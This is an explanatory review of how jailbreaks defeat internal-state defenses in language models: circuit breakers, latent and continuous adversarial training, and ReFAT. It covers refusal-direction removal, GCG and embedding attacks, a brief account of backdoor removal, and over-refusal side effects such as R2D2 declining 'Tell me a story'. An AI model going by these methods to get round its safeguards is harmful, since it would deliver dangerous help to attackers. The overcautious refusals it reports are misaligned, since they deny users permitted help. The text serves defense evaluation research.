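# Attacks on circuit breakers and latent adversarial training by attackers who know the defense

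## What it means to attack a defense with knowledge of it

Companies that offer large language models as chat assistants train them to refuse requests for harmful help. A jailbreak is an input that gets past this refusal. From 2024 on, several research groups proposed defenses that act on a model's internal states, the numbers it computes as it processes text, and not only on its replies. The best known are circuit breakers (in their main form, representation rerouting), which train a model so that harmful text no longer produces its usual internal states, and latent adversarial training, which trains it to behave safely while the trainer disturbs those states. Developers reported large gains from both. How meaningful those gains are depends on who attacked the models and whether they knew about the defense.

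### From text to internal states

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. For each token it looks up a vector, typically a few thousand numbers long: the token's embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, a few dozen in most models. Each layer adds two things to every token's vector: a contribution that draws on the tokens before it (attention) and one computed from the vector itself (a small neural network, the MLP):

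$$x^{(l+1)} = x^{(l)} + \text{Attn}^{(l)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}$$

Here $x^{(l)}$ is a token's vector as it enters layer $l$, called the token's activation, or internal representation, at that layer. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into a probability for every entry in the vocabulary, picks an entry, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

Someone typing a prompt can only choose tokens from the model's vocabulary, but someone running the model on their own machine can feed it any embedding vector, including ones that don't correspond to any token.

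### Why refusal gives way

Developers first train a model on a huge amount of internet text, much of it objectionable, and then teach it to refuse by fine-tuning it on examples and ratings of good behavior. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, describe this fine-tuning as after-the-fact "repair" of a model that can already generate harmful content. The capability remains after fine-tuning, so an attacker only needs to keep the model from starting to refuse.

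*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) showed that a model's refusals may depend on a single direction in its activation space. To find this refusal direction, the researchers ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through a model and subtracted the mean activation for the harmless instructions from the mean for the harmful ones, $r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$. They did this at many layers and at several token positions just after the instruction, then kept the direction that worked best on held-out examples.

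It can be used in two ways. To remove it, one subtracts from every activation whatever part of it points along the arrow:

$$x' = x - \hat{r}\,(\hat{r}\cdot x)$$

where $\hat{r}$ is the arrow scaled to length one. Everything else in the activation stays as it was. The models, which normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful test instructions, now complied with many of them. To add it, one shifts the activations of a harmless request along the arrow, and then the models refuse harmless requests: one declined to list the health benefits of yoga. The pattern held in 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. The removal can also be written permanently into the weights, with no further training and no examples of harmful text.

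A later paper, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), compares eleven kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals because the model lacks some ability, and finds a distinct direction for each. Adding any of these directions still produces much the same trade-off between refusing more harmful requests and refusing more harmless ones (over-refusal), but removing a single direction leaves other components of refusal in place. *Minionese* (2026), a study of multilingual safety, reports that Wollschläger and colleagues identified cones of directions that can each control refusal, and that Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for "this request is harmful" from the direction for refusing. If Zhao and colleagues are right, a jailbreak can suppress the refusal while the internal sign of harmfulness stays intact, which is a large part of the appeal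 of detectors that read activations.

### Counting successes

The usual score for an attack is its attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests for which it gets a reply that a human or model judge rates as harmful. An attack that gets harmful replies to 30 of 200 requests has an ASR of 15%.

The number hides the question of how many tries the attacker had. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, take a request that yields a harmful reply one time in a hundred. An attacker with a single try succeeds 1% of the time. An attacker with 392 tries, who needs only one of them to work, succeeds with probability $1 - 0.99^{392}$, or about 98%. The 392 is not an invented figure. It comes from a published comparison that credited one attack with an ASR of 89% and another with 31%, where the better-looking attack had 392 chances per request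 and the other had one. Chouldechova and colleagues also tried no jailbreak at all: they put 160 requests to the model Llama 2 7B, sampled 50 varied replies to each, and got an ASR of 83%, against 31% that another group had reported for single tries. (Some of the 160 requests were barely harmful to begin with, such as one for tips on adult dating apps, so the 83% says more about counting than about danger.)

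Judges also make mistakes, and the mix of mistakes can differ between models. Suppose two models each give harmful replies to half of the requests, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. If it catches 90% of the first model's harmful replies but wrongly flags 30% of its harmless ones, the measured attack success rate is 60%. If those rates are 76% and 16% for the second model, its measured attack success rate is 46%. A defense that changes the style of a model's replies, for example by making them trail off into nonsense, could shift the judge's errors in this way.

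Standardization solves some of these problems. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) provides a shared set of 510 harmful behaviors, 400 of them text-only and the rest involving images, in areas such as cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, and misinformation. Of these, 100 are for tuning and 410 for testing. The researchers also supplied a classifier as the common judge, after checking how candidate judges handled difficult cases, such as a reply that opens with a refusal and then complies. They fixed the length of replies, because under the older word-matching judges length alone could change the attack success rate by up to 30%. Their first round tested 18 attack methods against 33 models and defenses, and no attack or defense was uniformly effective. Much of the evidence on circuit breakers uses HarmBench requests, though not always the same subset, judge or number of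 tries.

### Who can see what

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, a study of twelve defenses, distinguish three levels of access. At the lowest, the attacker sees only the replies. That is the position of anyone using a chatbot or a paid programming interface that returns text. At the next, the attacker also sees the probabilities that the model assigned to its possible next tokens. Some hosted services return a few of these. They help an attacker a great deal, since a change of wording that makes refusal slightly less likely shows up in the numbers well before it shows up in a reply. White-box access, the highest level, means having the weights, the activations and the means to compute how any internal quantity responds to a change in the input. (Black-box is the term for everything short of that.)

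For an open-weight model such as Llama, Qwen or Mistral, everyone who downloads it has white-box access. For a hosted model only the developer's staff and trusted partners have it, plus anyone who steals the weights. The holder of the weights also controls everything around the model. Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction from Llama-2 7B and measured an ASR of 22.6% on HarmBench when the model ran with its default system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before each conversation. Without the system prompt the figure was 79.9%. A real attacker with the weights would simply leave it out. (For Qwen 7B the system prompt made little difference: 79.2% with it, 74.8% without.)

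The same result can matter a lot for one model and very little for another. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) say that their own attack, which sets the input embeddings directly, is unrealistically strong as a threat to proprietary models and mostly relevant to open ones. Researchers still test under white-box conditions by default. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) explains that white-box access allows the strongest attacks, and so the most accurate estimate of robustness, and that the open release of models and defenses has made it practical. A defense that holds against someone with the weights should also hold against someone without them, but the reverse does not follow.

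### Searching for a prompt with gradients

The best-known automated white-box attack on text prompts is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), from the 2023 paper by Zou and colleagues. It leaves the harmful request unchanged and searches for a string of tokens to add after it. The search tries to raise the probability that the model will begin its reply with a chosen affirmative phrase, a goal known as token-forcing. The attack assumes that a model that has started to comply will usually continue.

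The search uses gradients, which show which way to nudge each number in the input to improve the score and roughly how much the nudge will help. This is nearly enough for attacking images, because pixel values can change slightly, but a token can only be replaced with another token. GCG therefore uses the gradient only to shortlist promising replacement tokens. It then runs the model on a batch of candidates to measure their actual scores, keeps the best, and repeats. By Nasr and colleagues' figures, finding one short string can take around a quarter of a million evaluations of the model.

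The attack by Zou and colleagues drew out 99 of 100 harmful behaviors from Vicuna-7B, an open model with fairly weak safety training. Prompts they optimized on small open models also worked on hosted models they had no inside access to, with success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 2.1% on Claude. Those models date from 2023, and the percentages are not evidence about current ones, but the results show that keeping the weights private is not a complete barrier.

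GCG's weakness as a test is its assumption that a model that begins an affirmative reply will go on to complete it. If a defense lets the model begin such a reply and then interrupts it, GCG will reach its optimization target but the attack will fail. Running GCG for longer cannot show whether a harmful reply was unreachable or GCG was optimizing for the wrong target.

### Static and adaptive attacks

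Knowing a defense is different from having access to the model. A static attack, such as a list of old jailbreak prompts, is prepared in advance and reused unchanged against every defense. An adaptive, or defense-aware, attack is designed or optimized against the particular defense it faces. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) adds the condition that the attacker starts work after the defense is complete and gets another turn if the defender then changes it.

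An attacker can have a model's weights and still attack without considering how its defense works, for example by running a published attack on a downloaded model. An attacker can also know the defense without having the weights. Nasr and colleagues tested MELON, which protects AI agents from instructions hidden in the material they read by running the model a second time on a dummy task and comparing the actions from the two runs. An automated search without information about this mechanism reached an ASR of 76%, and the same search reached 95% once the researchers gave it the paper and the implementation. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), which re-examines a detector that looks for jailbreaks in a model's activations, likewise separates access to the model's weights, activations and gradients from access to the detector's reference data, directions and alarm thresholds.

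Many tests fall between reusing old prompts and designing an attack for the specific defense. For example, a researcher may run GCG again on the defended model without changing its objective, which produces a new prompt with a generic method. Papers sometimes call this adaptive, but Nasr and colleagues disagree, and the case of the broken-off reply shows why.

Researchers came to distrust generic tests through work on image classifiers. Around 2013 they found that changes to a picture too small for a person to see could make a classifier mislabel it, and many proposed defenses followed. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses from a single 2018 conference whose inventors claimed they could withstand white-box attackers. Seven made the gradient useless to attackers but left the classifier's errors in place. Athalye and colleagues built attacks to get around this and defeated six of the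 seven completely and one in part. One defense randomly resized and padded each image, and its inventors had dismissed a stronger attack on it as "computationally impossible". Its accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero. The stronger of the other two defenses was adversarial training, which trains the classifier on attacks generated during training, and it held up as claimed. By 2020 nearly every new defense came with an adaptive evaluation by its own inventors, but this did not help much. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen defenses they selected, without new techniques. The inventors had often tested their defense with an attack tailored to an earlier one, and no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen.

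Computer security has long assumed that the attacker knows a system's design, a rule named after the nineteenth-century cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs. Defenders therefore cannot rely on attackers not having read the paper that describes the defense. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) applies the rule even where the attacker can only send queries. Part of a defense may stay secret, as an encryption key does, if the defender can easily replace it and nobody can work it out by querying the system. Fresh randomness at each use meets both conditions, but a fixed random vector added to every output fails the second, because an attacker who can guess the expected output can subtract it to recover the vector. Carlini and colleagues regard withstanding attackers who are unaware of the defense as a bare minimum that gives no sign of how the defense will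 fare later.

Defenses are harder to test well on language models than on image classifiers. *Position* (2025), a paper arguing that adversarial research on language models is making no progress, points out that work was slow even on the image problem, which had a clear definition, and that the new problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate. For images, automatic searches that needed little compute reliably found errors where errors existed. Nasr and colleagues report that the equivalent searches for text are slow and unreliable, and that skilled people routinely outperform them. A language-model defense that survives GCG, even a GCG retargeted at it, has therefore passed an easier test than an image classifier that survives a well-aimed gradient search.

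## How circuit breakers and latent adversarial training work, and what their developers measured

Representation rerouting changes the activations associated with harmful text, so that the model becomes incoherent when it starts to write such text. Latent adversarial training perturbs the activations during training and teaches the model to refuse despite the perturbations, without setting a target for the activations themselves.

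### Representation rerouting

Like the GCG paper, which Andy Zou also led, *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) starts from the point that refusal training leaves the harmful capability in place. Its method is to disrupt the internal states that produce harmful text.

The method needs two sets of text. The circuit-breaker set holds text the model should no longer be able to produce. The researchers built it by having a model without safety training write short harmful requests and replies in many categories, then removing any that closely resembled HarmBench's standard requests. The retain set holds text on which the model should work as before. It includes ordinary conversations from a public dataset called UltraChat and harmless requests that sound harmful, from a test set called XSTest. For Llama-3, which already refused fairly well,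 they also added refusals to the retain set to preserve this behavior.

Llama-3's refusals caused a second difficulty, because a model that refuses well may not enter a harmful state when it reads a harmful request, which leaves nothing to reroute. Zou and colleagues therefore deleted the requests from some examples and kept only the harmful replies. Adding these examples lowered the average ASR over six attacks from 5.8% to 2.5%.

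Training uses two copies of the model. One stays frozen, as a record of what the activations used to be. To the other the researchers attach small extra weight matrices, called LoRA adapters, in layers 0 to 20, and they train only those. At each step both copies read the same text and the training code compares their activations at layers 10 and 20. Write $h_{\text{orig}}$ for the frozen copy's activation and $h_{\text{cb}}$ for the trained copy's. On circuit-breaker text $x_s$ the loss, which training tries to lower, is

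$$\mathcal{L}_s = \text{ReLU}\big(\cos(h_{\text{orig}}(x_s),\, h_{\text{cb}}(x_s))\big)$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. ReLU replaces any negative number with zero. On retain text $x_r$ the loss is the distance between the two activations:

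$$\mathcal{L}_r = \lVert h_{\text{orig}}(x_r) - h_{\text{cb}}(x_r) \rVert_2$$

The total is a weighted sum whose weights shift as training goes on. At step $t$ of $T$,

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\Big(1-\frac{t}{2T}\Big)\mathcal{L}_s + \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\,\mathcal{L}_r$$

For Llama-3 the researchers set $\alpha$ to 10 and ran 150 steps. The weight on rerouting therefore fell from about 10 to 5, while the weight on retention rose from almost 0 to 5, so retention never outweighed rerouting. The whole procedure took 20 minutes on one GPU.

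Suppose an activation had only two numbers, and the frozen copy produced $(1, 0)$ for some harmful token. If the trained copy produces $(0.6, 0.8)$, the cosine similarity and the loss are both 0.6, and training will turn the vector further away from $(1, 0)$. At $(0, 1)$ the vectors are orthogonal and the loss is 0. At $(-1, 0)$ they point in opposite directions and the cosine is −1, but ReLU makes the loss 0.

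The loss depends only on a vector's direction, so in the same example $(6, 8)$ has the same loss as $(0.6, 0.8)$, and $(0, 500)$ has the same loss as $(0, 1)$. A real model's activations have thousands of dimensions, so an enormous range of directions is orthogonal or opposed to the original, and all of them minimize the loss. The loss doesn't reward a refusal or any other particular reply. Zou and colleagues also tried training harmful activations toward a random target vector, as an earlier method for making models forget knowledge does. On Llama-3, most versions of this failed to train. On Mistral, the earlier method cut average ASR to 2.8%, compared with 7.0% for rerouting, but it also lowered the model's conversation score more.

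Zou and colleagues examined the trained models' activations. When they wrote the start of a harmful reply for the model to continue, the cosine similarity fell sharply from layer 10 onward, in most examples before the model had written anything itself. The activations often became much longer too, although the researchers had not trained for this. In one Mistral example with a disguised key word, the change came only after the model had begun writing. The researchers say this is common under attack, with the model starting on harmful content and then drifting into meaningless text before it gives any useful information.

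### The claim that rerouting is attack-agnostic

Adversarial training usually prepares a model for particular attacks, so a new attack may get through. Zou and colleagues think rerouting avoids this problem because the representation behind a harmful output is "independent of any attack capable of eliciting it". If so, a defender only needs to collect examples of harmful replies, which form a smaller and better-defined set than the prompts that might produce them, and disrupt the representations that go with those replies. They therefore call the method attack-agnostic. They add that an attacker has to keep control through every step of a long reply, so each step gives the defense another chance to work.

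The argument assumes that harmful content of a given kind produces much the same activations however the attacker elicits it, and that what the model learns from a limited set of harmful texts carries over to text outside that set. The main evidence for these assumptions is that the method did well against many attacks without training on any of them.

Some of the developers' own findings count against the strong premise that a harmful reply has the same representation whatever came before it. Deleting the requests from the training examples would hardly have helped if this were true. When they trained on a single category of harm, protection was best within that category, and a narrow category such as cybercrime carried over less well than a broad one such as illegal activities, so the coverage of the training text matters a good deal. Rerouting also moves only the activations that the original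 model had for harmful text. The attacker faces the new model, which may have another way to produce the same text, and only a search can settle whether it does.

### What Zou and colleagues measured

They tested on HarmBench requests under ten conditions. HarmBench's classifier labeled the replies, and they checked its labels by hand. One condition used the plain request, and others used old hand-written jailbreaks, translations into six languages, and GCG. In PAIR, another language model repeatedly rewrites the request based on the target's replies. Three attacks need more control over the model. Prefilling supplies the opening words of the model's reply, the embedding attack optimizes input vectors directly, and a representation attack shifts the activations along directions linked to refusal.

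The table also has columns for R2D2, a Mistral model that Mazeika and colleagues trained against GCG prompts, and Cygnet, a Llama-3 model to which Zou and colleagues applied rerouting and other methods of controlling activations. MT-Bench scores conversation out of 10. The last row gives the average score on six standard tests of knowledge and reasoning.

| | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B, rerouted | Cygnet | Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B, rerouted | R2D2 |
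|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Average ASR, ten conditions (%)** | 38.1 | 3.8 | 0.8 | 76.7 | 9.8 | 31.7 |
| No attack | 12.4 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 57.8 | 4.9 | 16.5 |
| PAIR | 18.7 | 7.5 | 0.0 | 69.5 | 23.3 | 59.9 |
| GCG | 44.5 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 88.7 | 11.2 | 7.8 |
| Prefilling | 84.9 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 95.0 | 4.9 | 46.9 |
| Embedding attack | 80.4 | 9.6 | 7.9 | 92.1 | 15.7 | 46.3 |
| Representation attack | 91.2 | 8.7 | 0.0 | 73.7 | 6.2 | 30.7 |
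| **MT-Bench** | 8.05 | 8.00 | 8.21 | 7.60 | 7.53 | 6.00 |
| **Knowledge and reasoning** | 68.8 | 68.3 | 71.9 | 65.4 | 65.4 | 61.2 |

The most striking result is for prefilling, where Llama-3 continued a harmful opening 84.9% of the time before rerouting and 3.3% after. This is consistent with a defense that acts in the middle of a reply. R2D2 did slightly better than rerouting against GCG, the attack used in its training, and much worse against prefilling and the embedding attack.

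The developers measured small side effects. MT-Bench scores fell by less than 0.1 on both models. Mistral's average on the other tests didn't change, though its HellaSwag score fell by 2.2 points. Llama-3's refusal rate on 500 harmless requests from real users rose from 2.2% to 6.2%. Zou and colleagues also tested the method on a model that reads images, where the success rate of an attack using altered images fell from 91.0% to 14.3%. On an AI agent that the attacker forces to begin with a chosen function call, harmful compliance fell from 82% to 14%. The researchers limit their claims to single-turn conversations.

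The headline averages give plain requests, with no attack, the same weight as attacks through the embeddings. An attacker would use whatever works best, which for the rerouted Mistral was PAIR, with a 23.3% success rate. A patient attacker would also try several methods on each request, and the table doesn't show how many requests succeeded with at least one method.

The bigger limit is that none of the attacks Zou and colleagues ran, as they describe them, was tailored to rerouting. They chose their hyperparameters, such as $\alpha$, using static attack cases from HarmBench's validation set. The hand-written prompts and translations they tested were also static. GCG and the embedding attack both searched for an affirmative opening, which is the wrong target for a defense that lets a reply begin and then breaks it off. The prefilled openings were generic, and Zou and colleagues note that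 openings written for the specific request can work better. The representation attack followed a standard recipe that predates rerouting. Although the embedding attack had strong access to the model, its objective was ordinary, and Schwinn and Geisler later raised its success rate to 100%. Outside testers also jailbroke Cygnet in public.

Zou and colleagues were more guarded about a detector they trained on the same data to halt generation when the activations looked harmful. With the stronger version of the detector, Llama-3's average ASR over five conditions was 6.8%, against 3.1% with rerouting. They pointed out that the attacker in this test didn't know about the detector or optimize against it. The attackers who faced rerouting didn't know about that defense or optimize against it either.

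### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training adapts a method from image classification. Ordinary adversarial training solves a problem with two nested parts:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in T(x)} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

For an input $x$ with correct output $y$, the inner search looks for the change $\delta$, within a permitted set $T(x)$, that makes the model $f_\theta$ perform worst. The outer step adjusts the weights $\theta$ so that the model performs well despite that change. The two steps alternate throughout training, so the search targets the model's current weights.

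For language models, the inner search takes the most computation because a prompt consists of discrete tokens. R2D2 ran a reduced version of GCG inside the training loop and needed thousands of model evaluations for a single update of an attack. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) instead perturbed the activations, which gradients can adjust directly. Activations also represent text more abstractly than tokens do, so the researchers hoped that one perturbation might stand in for many different prompts.

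Split the model into a lower part $f_\theta$, which turns a prompt into activations, and an upper part $g_\theta$, which turns activations into a reply. For each harmful request $x_i$ the trainer has a refusal $y_i$ and a harmful reply $\tilde{y}_i$. The inner search finds the perturbation that makes the harmful reply most likely:

$$\delta_i^* = \arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2 \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta),\, \tilde{y}_i\big)$$

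and the outer update trains the model to refuse while that perturbation is in place:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i^*),\, y_i\big)$$

The inner step now minimizes the loss on the harmful reply, because a low loss there means a successful attack. This minimization has the same role as the maximization in the general formula. Sheshadri and colleagues call this version targeted. An earlier, untargeted version only pushed the model away from the good reply, without pushing it toward any particular reply. In their comparison, the untargeted version did about as well as the targeted one against some attacks and much worse against GCG and prefilling.

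The search repeatedly takes a small step along the gradient and, whenever the perturbation's length exceeds the bound $\epsilon$, shrinks it back to $\epsilon$. Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed only the prompt tokens, at four layers spaced through the network, each with its own bound.

Their outer loss has three parts. With the perturbation applied, one part rewards the refusal and another penalizes the harmful reply. The penalty is $-\ln(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the harmful reply, so it falls from 2.3 to 0.1 as training lowers $p$ from 0.9 to 0.1. The third part covers harmless requests without the perturbation. For Llama-3, it penalized any drift from the original model's predictions.

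Sheshadri and colleagues combined LAT with perturbations of the input embeddings, so their jailbreak results are for the two methods together. On Llama-3-8B, the attack success rate fell from 48.8% to 6.8% for prefilling, from 19.7% to 0.9% for GCG and from 8.9% to 3.3% for PAIR. The unweighted average across their six tests, one of which used the unmodified request, fell from 19.6% to 1.8%. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%, and the model still answered 99.8% of a set of harmless requests. Training took nine times as much compute as ordinary refusal training, and R2D2 took more than 6,500 times as much.

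None of the six tests was designed specifically against LAT, and none attacked the embeddings or activations, although LAT trains the model against such perturbations. Sheshadri and colleagues list evaluation with attacks of that kind as future work. They also tried to break the model by hand and found it fairly hard, but reported a prompting strategy that still worked.

The same paper also tested LAT on backdoors, which is a more direct test of whether it can protect against inputs nobody has thought of. A backdoor is a hidden trigger phrase that makes a model misbehave. Sheshadri and colleagues took five models with planted backdoors and trained them without knowing the trigger. Ordinary preference training barely weakened some of the backdoors. In one model, the average quality score of replies to prompts containing the trigger was −12.9 before training, −8.7 after ordinary training and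 2.7 after ordinary training with LAT.

### Perturbing the embeddings instead

In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) describe continuous adversarial training (CAT), which adds a small vector to the input embedding of each prompt token and adjusts it over ten gradient steps to make a harmful reply more likely. For Mistral-7B, the vector could be at most 5% as long as an average embedding. The outer loss again rewards the refusal, penalizes the harmful reply and preserves ordinary behavior. The first two terms stop contributing past a cutoff, because models trained too far on them refused everything.

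CAT's developers tested whether training a model against vectors that match no text would also protect it against text attacks. In their tests, it mostly did. GCG's success rate fell from 70% to 5% on the small model Gemma-2B and from 87.5% to 17.5% on Mistral-7B. Training with the same kind of loss but no perturbations did not help, so the protection came from the perturbations. CAT needed 234,000 model passes in total, compared with about 166 million for R2D2.

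PAIR's success rate fell only from 90% to 77.5% on Mistral and stayed at 40% on Phi-3, a small Microsoft model. PAIR rewrites the whole request, which may take the prompt much further from the original than a small change to each embedding does. A variant of CAT that builds on preference training reduced the success rates of GCG, PAIR and a third attack, AutoDAN, to 0% on Phi-3, which is the basis for the paper's "up to 100%" robustness. However, these tests used 40 HarmBench requests, and zero successes in 40 is compatible with a true success rate of around 7%.

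Xhonneux and colleagues also ran an attack that its inventors call adaptive, and its success rate fell from 100% on the original Phi-3 to 0% on the CAT version. The attack had been published the month before and they used its published commands, so it adapted to the model's outputs but was not designed with knowledge of CAT. The attack that most closely matched CAT's assumptions was an embedding attack, which they ran to check their gradients. The trained models resisted it better than the originals when it stayed within the size limit used in training, but it broke every model when there was no limit.

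CAT made the models less useful. Gemma's MT-Bench score dropped from 5.76 to 4.64. Phi-3 answered 65% of 40 harmless requests phrased like HarmBench's, down from 97.5%, and R2D2 answered 42.5%. R2D2 would refuse "Tell me a story" but comply with a politer wording of the same request. Xhonneux and colleagues found that the usual evaluations had hidden such problems because they used the chat format for safety tests but not for utility tests such as MMLU. A model could therefore do well on both kinds of test while being too cautious in the chat format, the only one real users encounter. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) is an attempt at a theoretical explanation of CAT.

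### Simulating the loss of the refusal direction

Searching for a perturbation takes time even in a continuous space, so Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) avoid the search in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*. They compared the activations of harmful requests with those of the same requests after successful attacks by GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and hand-written prompts. All four attacks moved the activations roughly opposite to the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues had found. When Yu and colleagues restored the refusal component to its usual value for harmful requests, the attacks mostly stopped working. Removing the refusal direction could therefore imitate an attack with little computation.

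Refusal feature adversarial training, or ReFAT, does this on half of the harmful training examples. With $H(x)$ for the activations, $R$ for the refusal directions at the various layers and $p = 0.5$, the loss on a harmful request $x$ with refusal $y$ is

$$-\,p\,\log f_\theta\big(y \mid x,\, H(x)-R\big) \;-\; (1-p)\,\log f_\theta\big(y \mid x,\, H(x)\big)$$

Another loss term trains the model to answer harmless requests normally. Because the refusal direction shifts as the weights change, the trainer recomputes it every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. This adds about half a forward pass per step, whereas CAT and LAT add ten forward and ten backward passes. After training, the model runs normally, with nothing removed.

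Yu and colleagues compared the methods on Llama-3-8B, using 400 harmful requests and the average verdict of three judges.

| Training | GCG (ASR, %) | PAIR (ASR, %) | Refusal direction removed (ASR, %) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 27.1 | 29.9 | 53.3 | 7.24 |
| Ordinary refusal training | 28.3 | 29.1 | 50.8 | 6.85 |
| R2D2 | 22.5 | 19.4 | 43.9 | 6.66 |
| CAT | 11.8 | 16.1 | 36.5 | 6.94 |
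| LAT | 9.1 | 20.7 | 45.0 | 6.54 |
| ReFAT | 13.3 | 11.5 | 10.4 | 6.98 |

ReFAT's clearest lead is against removal of the refusal direction, the attack it was trained against. An attacker who knew about ReFAT would presumably look for ways to get harmful replies that don't depend on that direction, and Yu and colleagues didn't run such a search. They did find that many of the GCG prompts that still succeeded had pushed the model into another language or into slang, far from the plain English instructions that define the refusal direction.

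In the LAT row, removing the refusal direction still drew harmful replies to 45.0% of requests, not much below the 53.3% for the model without LAT. Anyone with the weights can make this change, and it isn't limited to the size of the perturbations used in LAT training.

The row also allows a rare check on a developer's own figures, because Yu and colleagues tested the LAT model that Sheshadri and colleagues had released. Sheshadri and colleagues reported 0.9% for GCG and 3.3% for PAIR, while Yu and colleagues measured 9.1% and 20.7%. The two groups used different requests and judges, which alone can change the numbers substantially. For the original Llama-3-8B under GCG, Zou and colleagues report an ASR of 44.5%, Yu and colleagues 27.1%, and Sheshadri and colleagues either 19.7% or 59.6%, depending on which of two judges scores the replies.

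## Attacks on continuous inputs

Zou and colleagues reported that an attack on the input embeddings made the rerouted Mistral-7B give harmful replies to 15.7% of requests and the rerouted Llama-3-8B to 9.6%. An attacker who can choose the input vectors freely should almost always succeed, so either rerouting was remarkably effective or the attack was weak.

### Why vectors are easier to search than words

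An embedding attack and GCG usually share the goal of token-forcing, with some affirmative phrase $y$ as the target. If $x$ is the request and $E$ stands for the extra input vectors that the attacker controls, both try to solve

$$\min_E\; L(E) = -\log p_\theta(y \mid x, E)$$

In GCG, every vector in $E$ must be the embedding of a real token. Llama-3 has about 128,000 tokens, so there are roughly $10^{102}$ ways to fill 20 places. In an embedding attack each vector can be any list of 4,096 numbers. That space is larger still, but it is much easier to search, because the attacker can move through it in steps as small as they like. Close to the current point,

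$$L(E+\delta) \approx L(E) + g\cdot\delta$$

where $g$ is the gradient. If the attacker chooses $\delta = -\eta g$ with a small $\eta$, the loss falls by about $\eta\lVert g\rVert^2$, and they can repeat this until the phrase is nearly certain. Swapping one token for another forces a jump of fixed length, often so long that the approximation is useless, hence GCG's large batches of trial runs.

Embedding attacks can take much less computation than GCG. In the experiments in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper et al., 2025), an embedding attack took 600 forward and 600 backward passes, while GCG took 5,120 to 25,600 forward passes and a few dozen backward passes. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2023), an early paper on embedding attacks, Schwinn et al. called them considerably more powerful than attacks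 on text and asked whether anyone could protect an open model against them.

### Why an attack without limits should always succeed

An attacker who can change every pixel of an image without limit can turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, so an unbounded attack on an image classifier must reach 100% success. If it doesn't, the attack is at fault, and Athalye and colleagues treated this as one of the warning signs that a defense was hiding its gradients.

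The same check works for language models. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), which introduces a newer defense, tests several defenses with embedding attacks. It restricts the attacker because otherwise the attacks "essentially always succeed against all methods".

For a language model, the argument also requires that the model can still write the harmful text. If training had removed that ability, an attacker could force an affirmative opening but would get nothing useful after it. With enough freedom, an attacker could also force a whole reply word by word, but would need to have the text already. Zou and colleagues described rerouting as removing a model's ability to produce harmful output, so one could read 15.7% as a sign that the ability was mostly gone.

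Their own control results made that reading doubtful. The embedding attack succeeded on 92.1% of requests to Mistral and 80.4% to Llama-3 when the same two models had no rerouting and the ability was certainly intact. On Llama-3 it did worse than prefilling (84.9%), which involves no optimization. An attack that fails on one request in five with no added defense is not running at full strength, and there is no reason to think it came any closer to full strength on a harder target.

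### The re-test by Schwinn and Geisler

In July 2024, a month after the circuit-breaker paper appeared, Schwinn and Geisler reran the embedding attack on the two rerouted models with three changes.

The attackers replaced the developers' optimizer, which took steps in proportion to the gradient and so moved slowly wherever the gradient was small. The new optimizer uses only the gradient's sign, moving every number in the input up or down by the same amount. The attackers also started the search from meaningful text instead of the developers' meaningless filler, and sampled up to 20 replies per request, where the developers had judged one.

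| Embedding attack (ASR, %) | Mistral-7B, rerouted | Llama-3-8B, rerouted |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' original test | 15.7 | 9.6 |
| New optimizer and starting point | 57.2 | 51.7 |
| The same, with up to 20 replies per request | 100 | 100 |

The new optimizer and starting point require no extra compute. The improved attack also reached 100% success against models without circuit breakers, a check that the original attack had failed.

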